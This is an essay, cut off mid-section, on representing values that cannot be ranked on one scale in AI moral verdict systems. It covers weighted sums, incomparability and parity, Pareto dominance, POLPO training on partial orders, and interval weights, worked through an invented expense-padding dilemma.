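# Partial orders, interval weights and set-valued scores for values that cannot be ranked on one scale

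## What does a single score for each option say, and what can it not say?

People ask language models moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise, whether to report a colleague, or what they owe a parent who is ill. These questions usually involve conflicting values, such as honesty and kindness, so answering them means deciding, explicitly or implicitly, how much each value counts. One common method is for a program to list the values at stake, score each option on each value, multiply each score by the value's weight, and add up the products. The program then picks the option with the highest total.

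A *verdict system* is a language model, or a program built on one, that scores the values at stake in a case and returns a judgment on the options. A *value score* measures how well an option does on one value, such as honesty. A *weight* measures how much one value counts relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1.

Giving each option a single score always produces a ranking, but philosophers and decision theorists have doubted for decades that a ranking always exists. They have developed formal alternatives that leave some pairs of options unranked. These alternatives compare options value by value, use ranges of weights or whole sets of weightings, or apply the outranking methods of multi-criteria decision analysis, which studies choices under several criteria at once. Whether any of them is worth the extra work depends on what a single score leaves out.

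### From a list of values to a verdict

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and unusually explicit version of the method, a model called Kaleido. To create the training data, the team gave 31,000 short human-written situations to GPT-4 and collected the roughly 218,000 values, rights and duties that it connected with them. Kaleido, a much smaller model, learned four tasks from this data. Given a situation, it generates a value, right or duty that might bear on it. Given a situation and a value, it classifies the value as relevant or not, labels its *valence* (whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context), and writes a sentence of explanation. For example, when the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes it, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is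 not relevant.

The relevance score is the probability that the model assigns to "relevant" rather than "irrelevant", and valence is also expressed as probabilities of its labels. The full system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance, and then removes near-duplicates, leaving about eight.

Sorensen and colleagues did not build Kaleido to hand down judgments, but they showed how little it takes to get one out of it:

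V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the action, *v* runs over the values, rights and duties on the list, R(v|a) is the relevance of *v* to the action and V(v|a) is its valence. Relevance is used as a weight, but the weights need not add up to 1. Anyone can inspect the terms of the sum, and a user who rejects a value can set its weight to zero.

The relevance score R was trained with values that GPT-4 had listed for a situation as positive examples and values it had listed for other situations as negative ones. As the team notes, the score is therefore closer to the chance that GPT-4 would have mentioned the value. When the team collected 18 human judgments on each of 700 items, the score correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who found an item relevant. Even a perfect measure of relevance would be the wrong thing to multiply by, because a value such as honesty can be certain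 to come up in a case and still matter little there.

The formula was moderately accurate, matching the recorded label in 48 to 78 percent of cases across four collections of moral-acceptability judgments. Always giving the most common label would have matched 47 to 63 percent, and Delphi, a system trained directly on such judgments, matched 78 to 87 percent. The team also measured the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the possible verdicts. High entropy picked out scenarios that other researchers had classed as ambiguous or controversial, so the output does carry some information about how difficult a case is. But one entropy figure cannot distinguish between a case where the values are evenly balanced, a case that the prompt describes badly, and a case where the values cannot readily be compared.

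Kaleido is now an older model, listed in the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) beside methods from 2025 and 2026, but several of the newer designs keep its basic division of labour. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) replaces the trained valence label with a prompt that leads a model step by step to "support" or "oppose". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a model a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and asks whether someone's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. *VISPA* (2026) scores a fixed set of values for relevance, keeps the top six and generates a comment for each. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o scores a model's answers for similarity and valence on the ten values of Schwartz's psychological theory, and the instructions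 forbid the answering model from offering a compromise or claiming that both options matter. In three of these four designs, the format alone rules out any answer that leaves the question open, including Kaleido's "either".

### Do models' own judgments add up?

A programmer can impose a weighted sum on any model, but language models may not add moral considerations together when nobody tells them how to combine them. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ten frontier models do.

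The study used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player's rating rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is stronger. The first round rated 229 acts. A model saw two people, each described by one act, and picked the morally better person. The second round rated 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts from different moral domains, such as care and loyalty, and the model again picked the better person. The ten models made 29,134 choices over both rounds. If a model judges a person by simply adding up the two acts, a profile's rating should follow from the sum of its two acts' ratings.

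The summed ratings mostly predicted the profile ratings, explaining 73 percent of the variance on average and between 56 and 80 percent for individual models. This is only limited support for addition, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, any rule on which both acts count for something will fit about this well. A sharper test is whether the models rate profiles with equal sums alike. One group of profiles combined an extreme virtue (the scale's example is running into a burning building for a stranger) with a minor wrong. The other combined two minor virtues (the scale's example is returning a lost wallet with the cash still in it). The average sums were nearly identical, at 2119.0 and 2120.1, yet all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 24.5 to 43.0.

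On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of 35 points means winning about 55 percent of comparisons, so this is a modest effect. It stayed positive in every model when a flexible curve replaced the straight-line fit, when human raters relabelled how extreme the acts were, and when profiles were matched individually. Profile ratings also rose more slowly than the sums overall, by only 0.86 points for each one-point rise in the sum. Part of that shortfall comes from the rating procedure, since a simulated judge that adds perfectly came out at 0.97. Correcting for this gives 0.89.

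The departures from addition also correlate between models, at 0.565 on average, so they are not just noise in one model. Humans seem less uniform. When 25 people judged five of the pairs in which one profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues, they agreed with the models in 62 percent of choices. They agreed in 91 percent of choices where one profile had a much higher sum.

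It is unclear how far this applies to verdict systems. The models judged people, whereas a verdict system judges options by several values. Each person had only two acts, so the design cannot distinguish adding from averaging. It also forced a choice every time, so it could not record a judgment that neither person was better.

### The friend with the padded expenses

From here on an example helps. All its numbers are invented.

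An employee discovers that a friend at work has padded an expense claim. There are four options: report the friend to the company (Report), talk to the friend first (Talk), ask someone for advice without naming anyone (Advice), or say nothing (Silence). Three values are at stake, and each option has a score from 0 to 100 on each of them. Let *c* be the weight of care. Honesty and fairness share the rest equally, so each has the weight (1 − c)/2. For Report the total is then

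90 × (1 − c)/2 + 30 × c + 80 × (1 − c)/2 = 85 − 55c

and the other totals follow in the same way.

| Option | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Total | c = 1/3 | c = 0.375 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 90 | 30 | 80 | 85 − 55c | 66.7 | 64.4 | 63 |
| Talk | 60 | 80 | 50 | 55 + 25c | 63.3 | 64.4 | 65 |
| Advice | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Silence | 20 | 70 | 20 | 20 + 50c | 36.7 | 38.8 | 40 |

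With equal weights (c = 1/3), Report wins. If care's weight rises to 0.4, Talk wins and the top three options change places completely, although the facts of the case and each option's score on each value are the same. The increase is only one fifteenth of the total weight, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would show care deserves two fifths rather than a third. A user who sees only "Report, 66.7" can't tell that the result depends on such a small difference in weight.

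Weights in working systems are often no better justified. According to Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the planning software in self-driving cars gives each candidate path a single score, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and so on, and engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Wang adds that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risk.

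### Why a total ranks every pair

Sensitivity to the weights is a practical problem. The next limitation would remain even if we found the right weights.

Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y". The relation is *transitive* if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. It is *complete* if for any two options x ≿ y or y ≿ x holds, or both; that is, of any two options one is better or they are equally good. A *partial order*, as the term will do service throughout, is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked. (Mathematicians would say "preorder" where ties can occur.)

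Suppose a verdict system treats x as at least as good as y exactly when x's total is at least as high as y's. Completeness then holds, because given any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. The system can therefore rank Report and Talk simply because each was given a number, without anyone having found that the two could be ranked. Transitivity also holds, because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. Conversely, if a ranking is transitive and complete, some assignment of numbers reproduces it, at least when the list of options is finite. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) relies on this standard result.

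Any procedure that ends in one number per option ranks every pair, whether or not it adds the scores. For example, a model with the premium on extreme acts might give Report's 90 for honesty more than its weighted share, and a neural network might combine the three scores in a way that nobody can write down.

The relation "is an ancestor of" is a familiar example of a ranking without completeness. It is transitive, but it leaves you and your cousin unranked, since neither of you descends from the other. Being unranked is different from being tied. When two options tie in a transitive ranking, whatever beats one also beats the other. Your mother, however, is your ancestor but not the ancestor of your cousin, her niece.

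Wasson and colleagues tested whether the moral choices of language models have the order that a total score presupposes. They gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each model went through 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, making 60 sets in all. A model fails the test when its choices form a cycle. For example, if it judges upsetting bystanders worse than damaging an ally's tanks, damaging the tanks worse than destroying a religious site, and destroying the site worse than upsetting bystanders, no scale of wrongness can reproduce its choices.

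In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking fitted the choices in the weak sense that, for every pair, the model put at least half of its probability on the option the ranking favours. With a threshold of nine tenths, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons, which is hard to justify because the order of presentation has no moral content. Averaging each model's probabilities over its 12 sets produced a transitive ranking for four of the five models. These four rankings closely resembled one another but matched none of the individual sets they came from.

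A verdict system that averages its scores over several prompts to reduce noise may produce order in the same way. The study is limited as evidence about current systems because the researchers read the probabilities off the first word-piece of each answer with the models' reasoning switched off. Models that reason first may give more orderly answers. Like the additivity test, the study also allowed no answer of "neither", so it tests transitivity but not completeness.

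### The small-improvement test

Adding a third option is enough to test completeness. When care's weight is c = 0.375, Report and Talk both total 64.375. They are equally good by this measure, so an employee who asks the system might as well choose between them at random.

In a fifth option, Report with help, the employee reports the friend and also helps the friend repay the money and prepare for the interview. Its scores are 90/40/80, so it matches Report on honesty and fairness and does ten points better on care. Its total is 68.125, which beats Report, as it should, and also beats Talk. It would beat Talk even if the improvement on care were a tenth of a point, because Report and Talk have equal totals and any gain on a value with a positive weight breaks the tie.

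A thoughtful judge may find neither Report nor Talk better, and agree that Report with help is better than Report. She may still find neither Report with help nor Talk better, because the kinder report also gives the friend no chance to put things right first. If all three judgments are correct, Report and Talk were never equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates it with dessert. Lemon sorbet tastes neither better nor worse to you than apple pie. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain pie, but not better than the sorbet. If two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. So if the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. It doesn't, so they are not equally good. The idea is older than Chang's name for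 it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it through Leonard Savage in 1954 and Ronald de Sousa in 1974 to Joseph Raz, whose example was a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, a choice that a slightly better legal career does not settle.

Changing the weight cannot make the total agree with the judge. Talk ties with Report with help at c = 3/7, about 0.429, but at that weight Talk beats plain Report by more than four points. Each pair ties at a different value of *c*, so no single value gives "neither is better" for both. A designer could instead count small differences as no difference, so that a gap under, say, five points leaves a pair open. At c = 0.375, Report with help leads Talk by 3.75, so this rule leaves the pair open, as the judge wants. But Report and Talk tie at that weight, so Report with help also leads plain Report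 by 3.75, and the rule counts adding the help as no improvement. Because the two leads are equal, any margin wide enough to give the first result at this weight also gives the second.

Wang concludes that a system that reduces a choice to maximising one function assumes that every pair of options can be ranked, so it cannot represent a pair that can't be. Wang also clarifies that the ranking fails between options, not between values as such. Honesty and care may be very different values, yet Report may still be plainly better than an option that does a little for care and nothing for honesty. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that because machine learning needs an objective with a single numerical value, there are choices that AI cannot and should not resolve. The premise is fair for systems that maximise such a number,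 but it does not apply to a program that outputs a partial order. Whether language models recognise unranked options when asked is an empirical question.

### What might be true of Report and Talk

Everything so far depends on the judge being right, especially in her third judgment, and philosophers disagree about what explains judgments like hers. They also use the word "incommensurable" in different senses. Chang calls two things incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement, but they can still be ranked. For example, a lifetime's achievement does more for your well-being than a slice of pie. For Wang, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word means that neither thing is better and they are not equally good. "Unranked" is the safer word for a method's output because it doesn't imply an explanation.

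One explanation is that Report is better, Talk is better, or they are equal, but the judge does not know which. We would then expect her not to let the small improvement decide, because she is unsure how far apart the options were to begin with. Wang rejects this view and calls it a minority position. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from language, holding that the logic of comparative words requires that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other.

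Chang answers with the dessert example, in which you have tasted both desserts, you are the authority on which tastes better to you right now, and no missing fact could settle the question. If the improvement seems too slight to detect, another dollop of cream can make it larger. This is persuasive for taste, but the employee has no such authority over what fairness requires. Chang openly extrapolates from desserts to weighty cases, with some support from the thought that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better. If the ignorance view is right, completeness is true after all. There is then a correct value of *c*, and the only mistake in using a single total is to treat that value as known.

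John Broome's explanation is vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not remove. "Better than" may have them too, and then it is neither true nor false that Report is better than Talk. In the example, care would plainly deserve more than a twentieth of the weight and less than nine tenths, but there would be no fact about whether 0.37 or 0.38 is correct. The small-improvement argument does not obviously rule this out, since a judge may mistake "not clearly better" for "not better". An advantage of the view is that it needs no new relations between values, only the vagueness of words, which everybody accepts. Broome also argues, more technically, that vagueness and true unrankedness cannot exist together, but critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle he relies on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Chang objects that if it were merely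 indeterminate what you ought to do, it would always be reasonable to settle the matter arbitrarily, which makes light of choices that people rightly find hard.

Report and Talk may instead be incomparable, which means it is false that either is better, false that they are equal, and no further relation holds between them. Raz holds a view of this kind. If it is right, completeness is false, and the difficulty is to explain how anyone could choose between such options for a reason. Raz answers that the chooser's wants can settle the choice. If a pear and a banana are incomparable as dessert, wanting the pear makes it rational to take the pear. Chang replies that if the want mattered from the start, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it did not, bringing it in changes the choice. Others ask less of a rational choice. For Amartya Sen, it is enough to take an option that is not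 worse than any other, and both Report and Talk meet that standard.

Chang's own explanation is *parity*, a fourth way for two options to be comparable, alongside better, worse and equal. She describes it through the difference in value between the options, which favours one side when one is better, is zero when they are equal, and is nonzero but favours neither side when they are on a par. Her reason for believing that such pairs are comparable is what she calls the chaining argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. Suppose the sculptor improves by small steps until he is Michelangelo. One small change in one respect should not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is more creative and "equally creative" seems wrong. Critics have attacked the argument. It resembles the old puzzles in which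 no single grain makes a heap, and this helps those who would explain such cases by vagueness instead.

Parity fits the judge's three verdicts. As Goodman notes, it is not transitive, so Report can be on a par with Talk, and Talk can be on a par with Report with help, even though Report with help is better than Report. But incomparability fits the verdicts equally well, and distinguishing it from parity requires formal models that record which preferences a reasonable person may hold.

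## How much can be settled without any weights?

Whatever explains the judge's verdicts on Report and Talk, some comparisons need no weights at all. When one option is at least as good as another on every value and better on at least one, it is better no matter how much each value counts. This relation is *Pareto dominance*. Writing s(x, v) for the score of option x on value v, x dominates y if

s(x, v) ≥ s(y, v) for every v, and s(x, v) > s(y, v) for at least one v.

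The employee's four options make six pairs. The table gives the option with the higher score on each value.

| Pair | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, Talk | Report | Talk | Report | unranked |
| Report, Advice | Report | Advice | Report | unranked |
| Report, Silence | Report | Silence | Report | unranked |
| Talk, Advice | Advice | Talk | Advice | unranked |
| Talk, Silence | Talk | Talk | Talk | Talk is better |
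| Advice, Silence | Advice | Silence | Advice | unranked |

Dominance ranks one pair of the six. The system can cross off Silence, and Report, Talk and Advice remain.

Talk beats Silence whatever weight c care has, because its total is higher by 35 − 25c, which is at least 10 points. Any dominant option likewise comes out ahead whatever the weights, because no term in the difference between the two totals is negative. Conversely, if y does better than x on even one value, y comes out ahead when nearly all the weight is on that value. So dominance ranks exactly those pairs on which all weightings with every weight above zero agree. It uses only the order of the scores on each value, not the size of the gaps, so it doesn't matter whether ten points of honesty are worth ten points of care.

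Dominance reproduces the three judgments that no total could. Report with help (90/40/80) dominates Report, and both are unranked against Talk. But dominance leaves options unranked too readily. If better help raised the care score to 79, one point below Talk's, Report with help would still lead Talk by 30 points on both honesty and fairness. Dominance would leave the pair unranked, though few thoughtful judges would.

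### Why longer lists of values settle less

Take two options whose scores on k values are random, continuous and independent of each other. On any one value the first option scores higher with probability 1/2, and ties have probability zero. It scores higher on all k values with probability (1/2)^k. The second option has the same chance, so dominance ranks the pair with probability

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

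| Values | Share of pairs that dominance ranks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

With six values for VISPA and about eight for Kaleido, existing designs are already near the bottom of the table.

The number of surviving options behaves in the same way. With three independent values, a given option scores below j particular others on all three values with probability 1/(j + 1)³. Adding and subtracting these overlapping chances gives the average number of options that survive out of four:

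4 × (1 − 3/2³ + 3/3³ − 1/4³) ≈ 2.9.

The employee's three survivors are therefore typical. With ten values, an average of about 3.99 out of four options survive, so the filter hardly ever removes anything.

Real scores are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the share of pairs that dominance ranks. Honesty and fairness put the employee's four options in the same order, so the example has only two distinct orders. If these were independent, we would expect dominance to rank half of the six pairs. It ranks only one of the six pairs because care puts the options in almost the reverse order. I expect similar conflict in most cases that people bring to a verdict system, since people rarely ask for advice about an option that is worse in every respect.

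A trivial value can undo a dominance ranking as easily as a serious one. Suppose we add a fourth value, sparing the employee an awkward afternoon, on which Silence scores 100 and Talk scores 40. Talk no longer dominates Silence. The other five pairs stay unranked, because an extra value can never rank a pair on which the existing values already conflict, so all six pairs are now unranked. A weighted total handles this much better. If the new value gets one hundredth of the weight, Talk still beats Silence by more than nine points.

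Small scoring errors cause similar trouble, especially where options tie. Report with help matches Report on honesty and fairness, but a system that scores each option separately might give Report with help 79 for fairness instead of 80, which is enough to block dominance. If every score carries a little random error, Report with help has an even chance of scoring lower on each of the two tied values, so it still dominates only about one time in four. Errors can also create dominance where none exists. Advice trails Silence by only six points on care, so scoring Advice seven points too high there would make it dominate Silence.

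An obvious repair is to treat gaps of up to, say, five points on a value as no difference. This works for the tied scores, but it can destroy transitivity. Suppose three options score 60/64/68, 64/68/60 and 68/60/64. The first trails the second by four points on two values, which is ignored, and leads by eight on the third, so the first is better. By the same reasoning the second beats the third and the third beats the first, which forms a cycle, so the relation is no longer even a partial order.

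### Three different cases, one result

The case of the very helpful report suggests a more basic limitation of dominance. Wang argues that it cannot identify hard choices, because it gives the same result in three quite different situations.

In the first, one option is plainly better but does slightly worse on something. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust does not dominate, because only the other option includes the cake. Advice and Silence are a milder case. Advice leads by 44 points on both honesty and fairness and trails by six on care, so only someone who gives care more than 88 percent of the weight would prefer Silence.

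In the second situation the options are equally good. For example, someone might be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, because each has more of one fruit and less of the other. The third situation is a hard choice, in which another person finds neither of the same two bundles better, and would still find neither better if one apple were slightly larger. The two people compare the bundles differently because they trade apples against oranges differently. Dominance contains no information about those trade-offs, so both people can agree that neither bundle dominates.

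One reply is that dominance is used as a first filter, not to find hard choices, and should be judged by whether it throws out the right options. Wang accepts this description and gives an example in which the filter works as intended. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the cases treated. They identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But Wang objects that no later step in the standard optimisation pipeline can identify hard choices either, since a weighted total ranks every remaining pair.

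I think the reply successfully defends the filter, but Wang's complaint still holds against anyone who presents the survivors as a list of hard choices. A later step that uses several weightings, such as the one Wang proposes, could separate Advice and Silence from Report and Talk.

Even as a filter, dominance can discard an option too soon if the list of values is incomplete. This may have happened to Silence if the employee has reason to fear retaliation and the system left personal safety off the list. A discarded option may also need to be restored if the option that dominated it is unavailable. Only Talk dominates Silence, so if the friend is travelling and cannot be reached to talk, Silence should be considered again.

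### How often principles agree in practice

The 2^(1−k) formula assumes a kind of worst case, in which every value separates every pair of options. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) provide a more realistic count in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They studied PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two public datasets that developers use to train models for safety. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one of which a human annotator has marked as better.

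The team took 21 principles, such as avoiding harm, being helpful and protecting free speech, from an earlier project on writing principles for chatbots. GPT-4o compared every pair of answers on each principle separately, either favouring one answer or reporting no clear difference. The result is a *consensus* if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, a *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. Consensus is Pareto dominance with these coarse judgments in place of scores.

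| Dataset | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

With 21 independent continuous scores, dominance would rank about one pair in a million. Here it ranks two in five, or one in two. Part of the reason must be that the principles overlap, since a cruel answer will usually be harmful and threatening too. The option of reporting no clear difference also matters a great deal. A principle about conspiracy theories, for example, has no bearing on most prompts, and this option keeps it from blocking a consensus. Many of these pairs of chatbot answers also differ in quality rather than in which value they serve, so a collection of real dilemmas would presumably contain more conflict.

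Coarse judgments have a drawback, which the last column shows. Buyl and colleagues point out that reducing one kind of open case tends to increase the other. Adding principles may reduce indifference but will probably produce more conflict, and making principles narrower may reduce conflict but leave more pairs to which no principle applies. A designer therefore can't get more consensus just by lengthening or shortening the list.

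Human annotators went against the consensus of the principles in 28.9 percent of consensus cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary because no principle on the list supports the annotator's choice, which is a strong word for what they measured. The study assumes a perfect judge of each principle and then uses GPT-4o in that role, so some of these cases may be GPT-4o's mistakes. In others, the annotator may have cared about something that isn't among the 21 principles. GPT-4o itself departed from the consensus in less than 1 percent of cases in both datasets, but this is not independent evidence because GPT-4o also supplied the judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed from it in 9.3 and 6.9 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 and 7.7 percent. All of these models are now old. The figures suggest that dominance is less safe in practice than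 in the algebra, because the scores, the list of values or the annotators must be wrong fairly often.

When principles conflicted, the annotators did not follow a fixed order. In HH-RLHF they sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least with obedience, helpfulness and free speech, but no principle won every time. Razeghi (2026) concludes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a further judgment must enter somewhere, perhaps in the annotators' instructions or in a tie-breaking rule, and that the final label does not reveal it. A dataset can therefore appear to follow its principles even though somebody's unstated weights decided the contested cases.

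The conflict column can include choices that are not hard. Wang notes that a conflict between principles, as Buyl and colleagues define it, means that neither answer dominates the other. This covers the cake and the equally good fruit bundles as well as the real dilemma.

### Training on a partial order

These datasets require a choice on every pair, even when the principles don't support one. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that a model can learn directly from a partial order, without anyone having to rank the pairs that the order leaves unranked. Their method, POLPO, applies to tasks in which each answer goes through several automatic checks, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

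The usual approach combines the test results into one reward. An *all-pass* reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails one test scores the same as one that fails them all. A *pass-rate* reward is the share of tests passed, so it ranks programs by how many tests they pass, regardless of which ones. POLPO instead keeps each test's result separately.

Take the team's example of three programs and three tests, with 1 for a pass:

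| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A dominates C because it passes the test that C passes and one more. B passes only the third test, which A and C fail, so it is unranked against both. The small-improvement argument has the same pattern, with Report with help as A, Talk as B and Report as C. The pass-rate reward ranks A above B and ties B with C. If we instead treated both unranked pairs as ties, A would have to equal C, even though A dominates C.

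The next step is to list the partial order's *linear extensions*, which are the complete rankings consistent with it. Three programs have six possible rankings, and three of them put A above C: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. For the employee's four options, 12 of the 24 rankings put Talk above Silence. Talk comes first in six of those twelve, and Report and Advice in three each. This lead doesn't justify recommending Talk, because it depends entirely on Silence being on the list. Without Silence, each of the three would come first equally often.

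POLPO doesn't choose among the linear extensions. It assigns each one a probability and trains the model to raise their sum. The probabilities come from a score s for each program, which measures how much more likely the model in training is to write that program than a fixed reference copy is. The chance of taking first place is proportional to e^s, the second place goes to one of the remaining programs by the same rule, and so on. (This is the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to turn scores into random rankings.)

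Suppose e^s is 3 for A and 1 for the other two. Then A-B-C has probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.30, A-C-B also has 0.30, and B-A-C has 1/5 × 3/4 = 0.15. The sum is 0.75. The general formula for this example is

P(A above C) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(C)),

which gives 3/4 again. B's score has dropped out. Training pushes A up relative to C and applies no pressure to the place of B, which is what leaving a pair unranked ought to mean. The model still has a score for every program internally, so POLPO uses a partial order as its teacher and does not produce one as its output.

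Yamashita and colleagues first tested this on FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise. For each number from 1 to 60, the program must print "Fizz" if one divisor divides it, "Buzz" if another does, "FizzBuzz" if both do, and otherwise the number itself. Each number was one test. The team ran each method five times on each of three pairs of divisors. POLPO reached a 90 percent chance of writing a fully correct program in every run, after roughly 100,000 sampled programs. The all-pass reward never reached that level within 512,000 samples. The pass-rate reward reached it in three of five runs on each of two divisor pairs, and in one of five on the third pair, 3 and 11.

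The only number up to 60 that is divisible by both 3 and 11 is 33. A program that handles everything except 33 passes 59 of 60 tests, so fixing that case would raise the pass-rate reward only slightly. At one point in training, the models with this reward passed 98 percent of the tests on average but had only a 0.03 percent chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.28 percent for POLPO. A verdict system that averages over many values could neglect one of them in the same way.

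The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model passed every check. The models for both scalar rewards were trained with GRPO, a common method. MBPP and APPS are collections of programming problems, and IFM5 tests whether a model follows up to five instructions at once.

| Task and model | Before training | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | POLPO |
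|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| IFM5, Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |

The APPS row comes from a single training run, and the lead on MBPP with the larger model is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The partial order also doesn't account for all of the gain. When the team trained on the same dominance relations one pair at a time, the small model solved only 39.7 percent of the MBPP problems, fewer than with either scalar reward in the table. On IFM5 the same pairwise method reached 61.0 percent, almost level with POLPO. So the gain seems to need both the partial order and the sum over rankings on programs, and to come mostly from the partial order on instructions.

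It is doubtful how much of this carries over to moral values. POLPO's checks are pass-or-fail program tests and formatting or content instructions, and the goal is an answer that satisfies all of them. In a dilemma like the employee's, no such answer exists. The team also acknowledges that the method learns nothing from a group of answers in which none dominates another. Such groups are common when values conflict. Still, the result shows that training does not need a complete ranking.

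### Rewards that contradict a unanimous preference

A weighted sum of value scores can settle too many comparisons, but it never contradicts dominance if every weight is positive. Rewards that a model learns from people's choices have no such guarantee. For these rewards, the agreement is between people instead of values, and a *unanimous* preference is one that all annotators share.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) starts from a theorem that Ge and colleagues published in 2024 about linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's numerical features. By the theorem, the usual ways of fitting such a reward to people's comparisons, including the standard Bradley–Terry method, can rank answer b above answer a even when every annotator prefers a.

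A linear reward can contradict preferences that every annotator shares. Suppose the only feature is length, and there are a short, a medium and a long answer. A linear reward either rises with length or falls with it, so the medium answer can never come first. If every annotator likes the medium answer best, the reward contradicts at least one of their shared preferences, whatever weight length receives. This happens because more length is not always better, and the same is true of most features that a model extracts from text.

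To measure how often this happens, Nasipuri and colleagues used a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four statements on a topic of public debate. They described each statement by 768 features and fitted rewards to samples of 500 topics. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences.

Their own method adds a separate correction to each statement's reward and requires the corrected rewards to respect all unanimous preferences. It keeps the corrections small and adds a penalty wherever the linear part alone falls short, then discards the corrections because they'd be useless for new statements. The remaining linear reward reversed 0.44 percent of the unanimous preferences and 1.72 percent of the majority ones. These figures measure the fit to preferences the team had observed, not how often the large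 neural reward models now in use make the same error.

The equivalent check for a verdict system takes little work. A developer can go through the pairs, find the ones that dominance ranks, and compare those rankings with the final verdict. If the system puts Silence above Talk, then the scores are wrong, the list lacks a value, or the ranking is mistaken, and no choice of weights can justify that order.

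## What do ranges of weights settle, and what do they leave open?

A weighted total requires exact weights, and dominance uses none. Most people have only a rough idea of what the weights should be. Few could say whether care deserves 0.37 or 0.38 of the weight in the employee's case, but many would agree that it deserves at least 0.3 and no more than 0.5. An *interval weight* records such an opinion as a lower and an upper bound.

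An *admissible weighting* is a complete assignment of weights that respects all the bounds and adds up to 1. Under the *unanimity rule*, one option counts as better than another only if it is ahead under every admissible weighting. If one option is ahead under some weightings and the other is ahead under others, the pair stays unranked. The relation is transitive, because if x leads y and y leads z under every admissible weighting, x also leads z under every one. The rule therefore produces a partial order.

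### Checking every weighting at once

There are infinitely many admissible weightings, but a program doesn't have to try them all. Suppose care's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the weights of honesty and fairness each lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the three weights add up to 1, any two of them fix the third, and the admissible weightings form a flat region with six corners. Writing h, c and f for the weights of honesty, care and fairness, Report's lead over Silence is

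70h − 40c + 60f.

This expression is linear, so it takes its smallest value at a corner. At the six corners the lead is 33, 34, 22, 24, 12 and 13 points. The smallest is positive, so Report is better than Silence at every admissible weighting.

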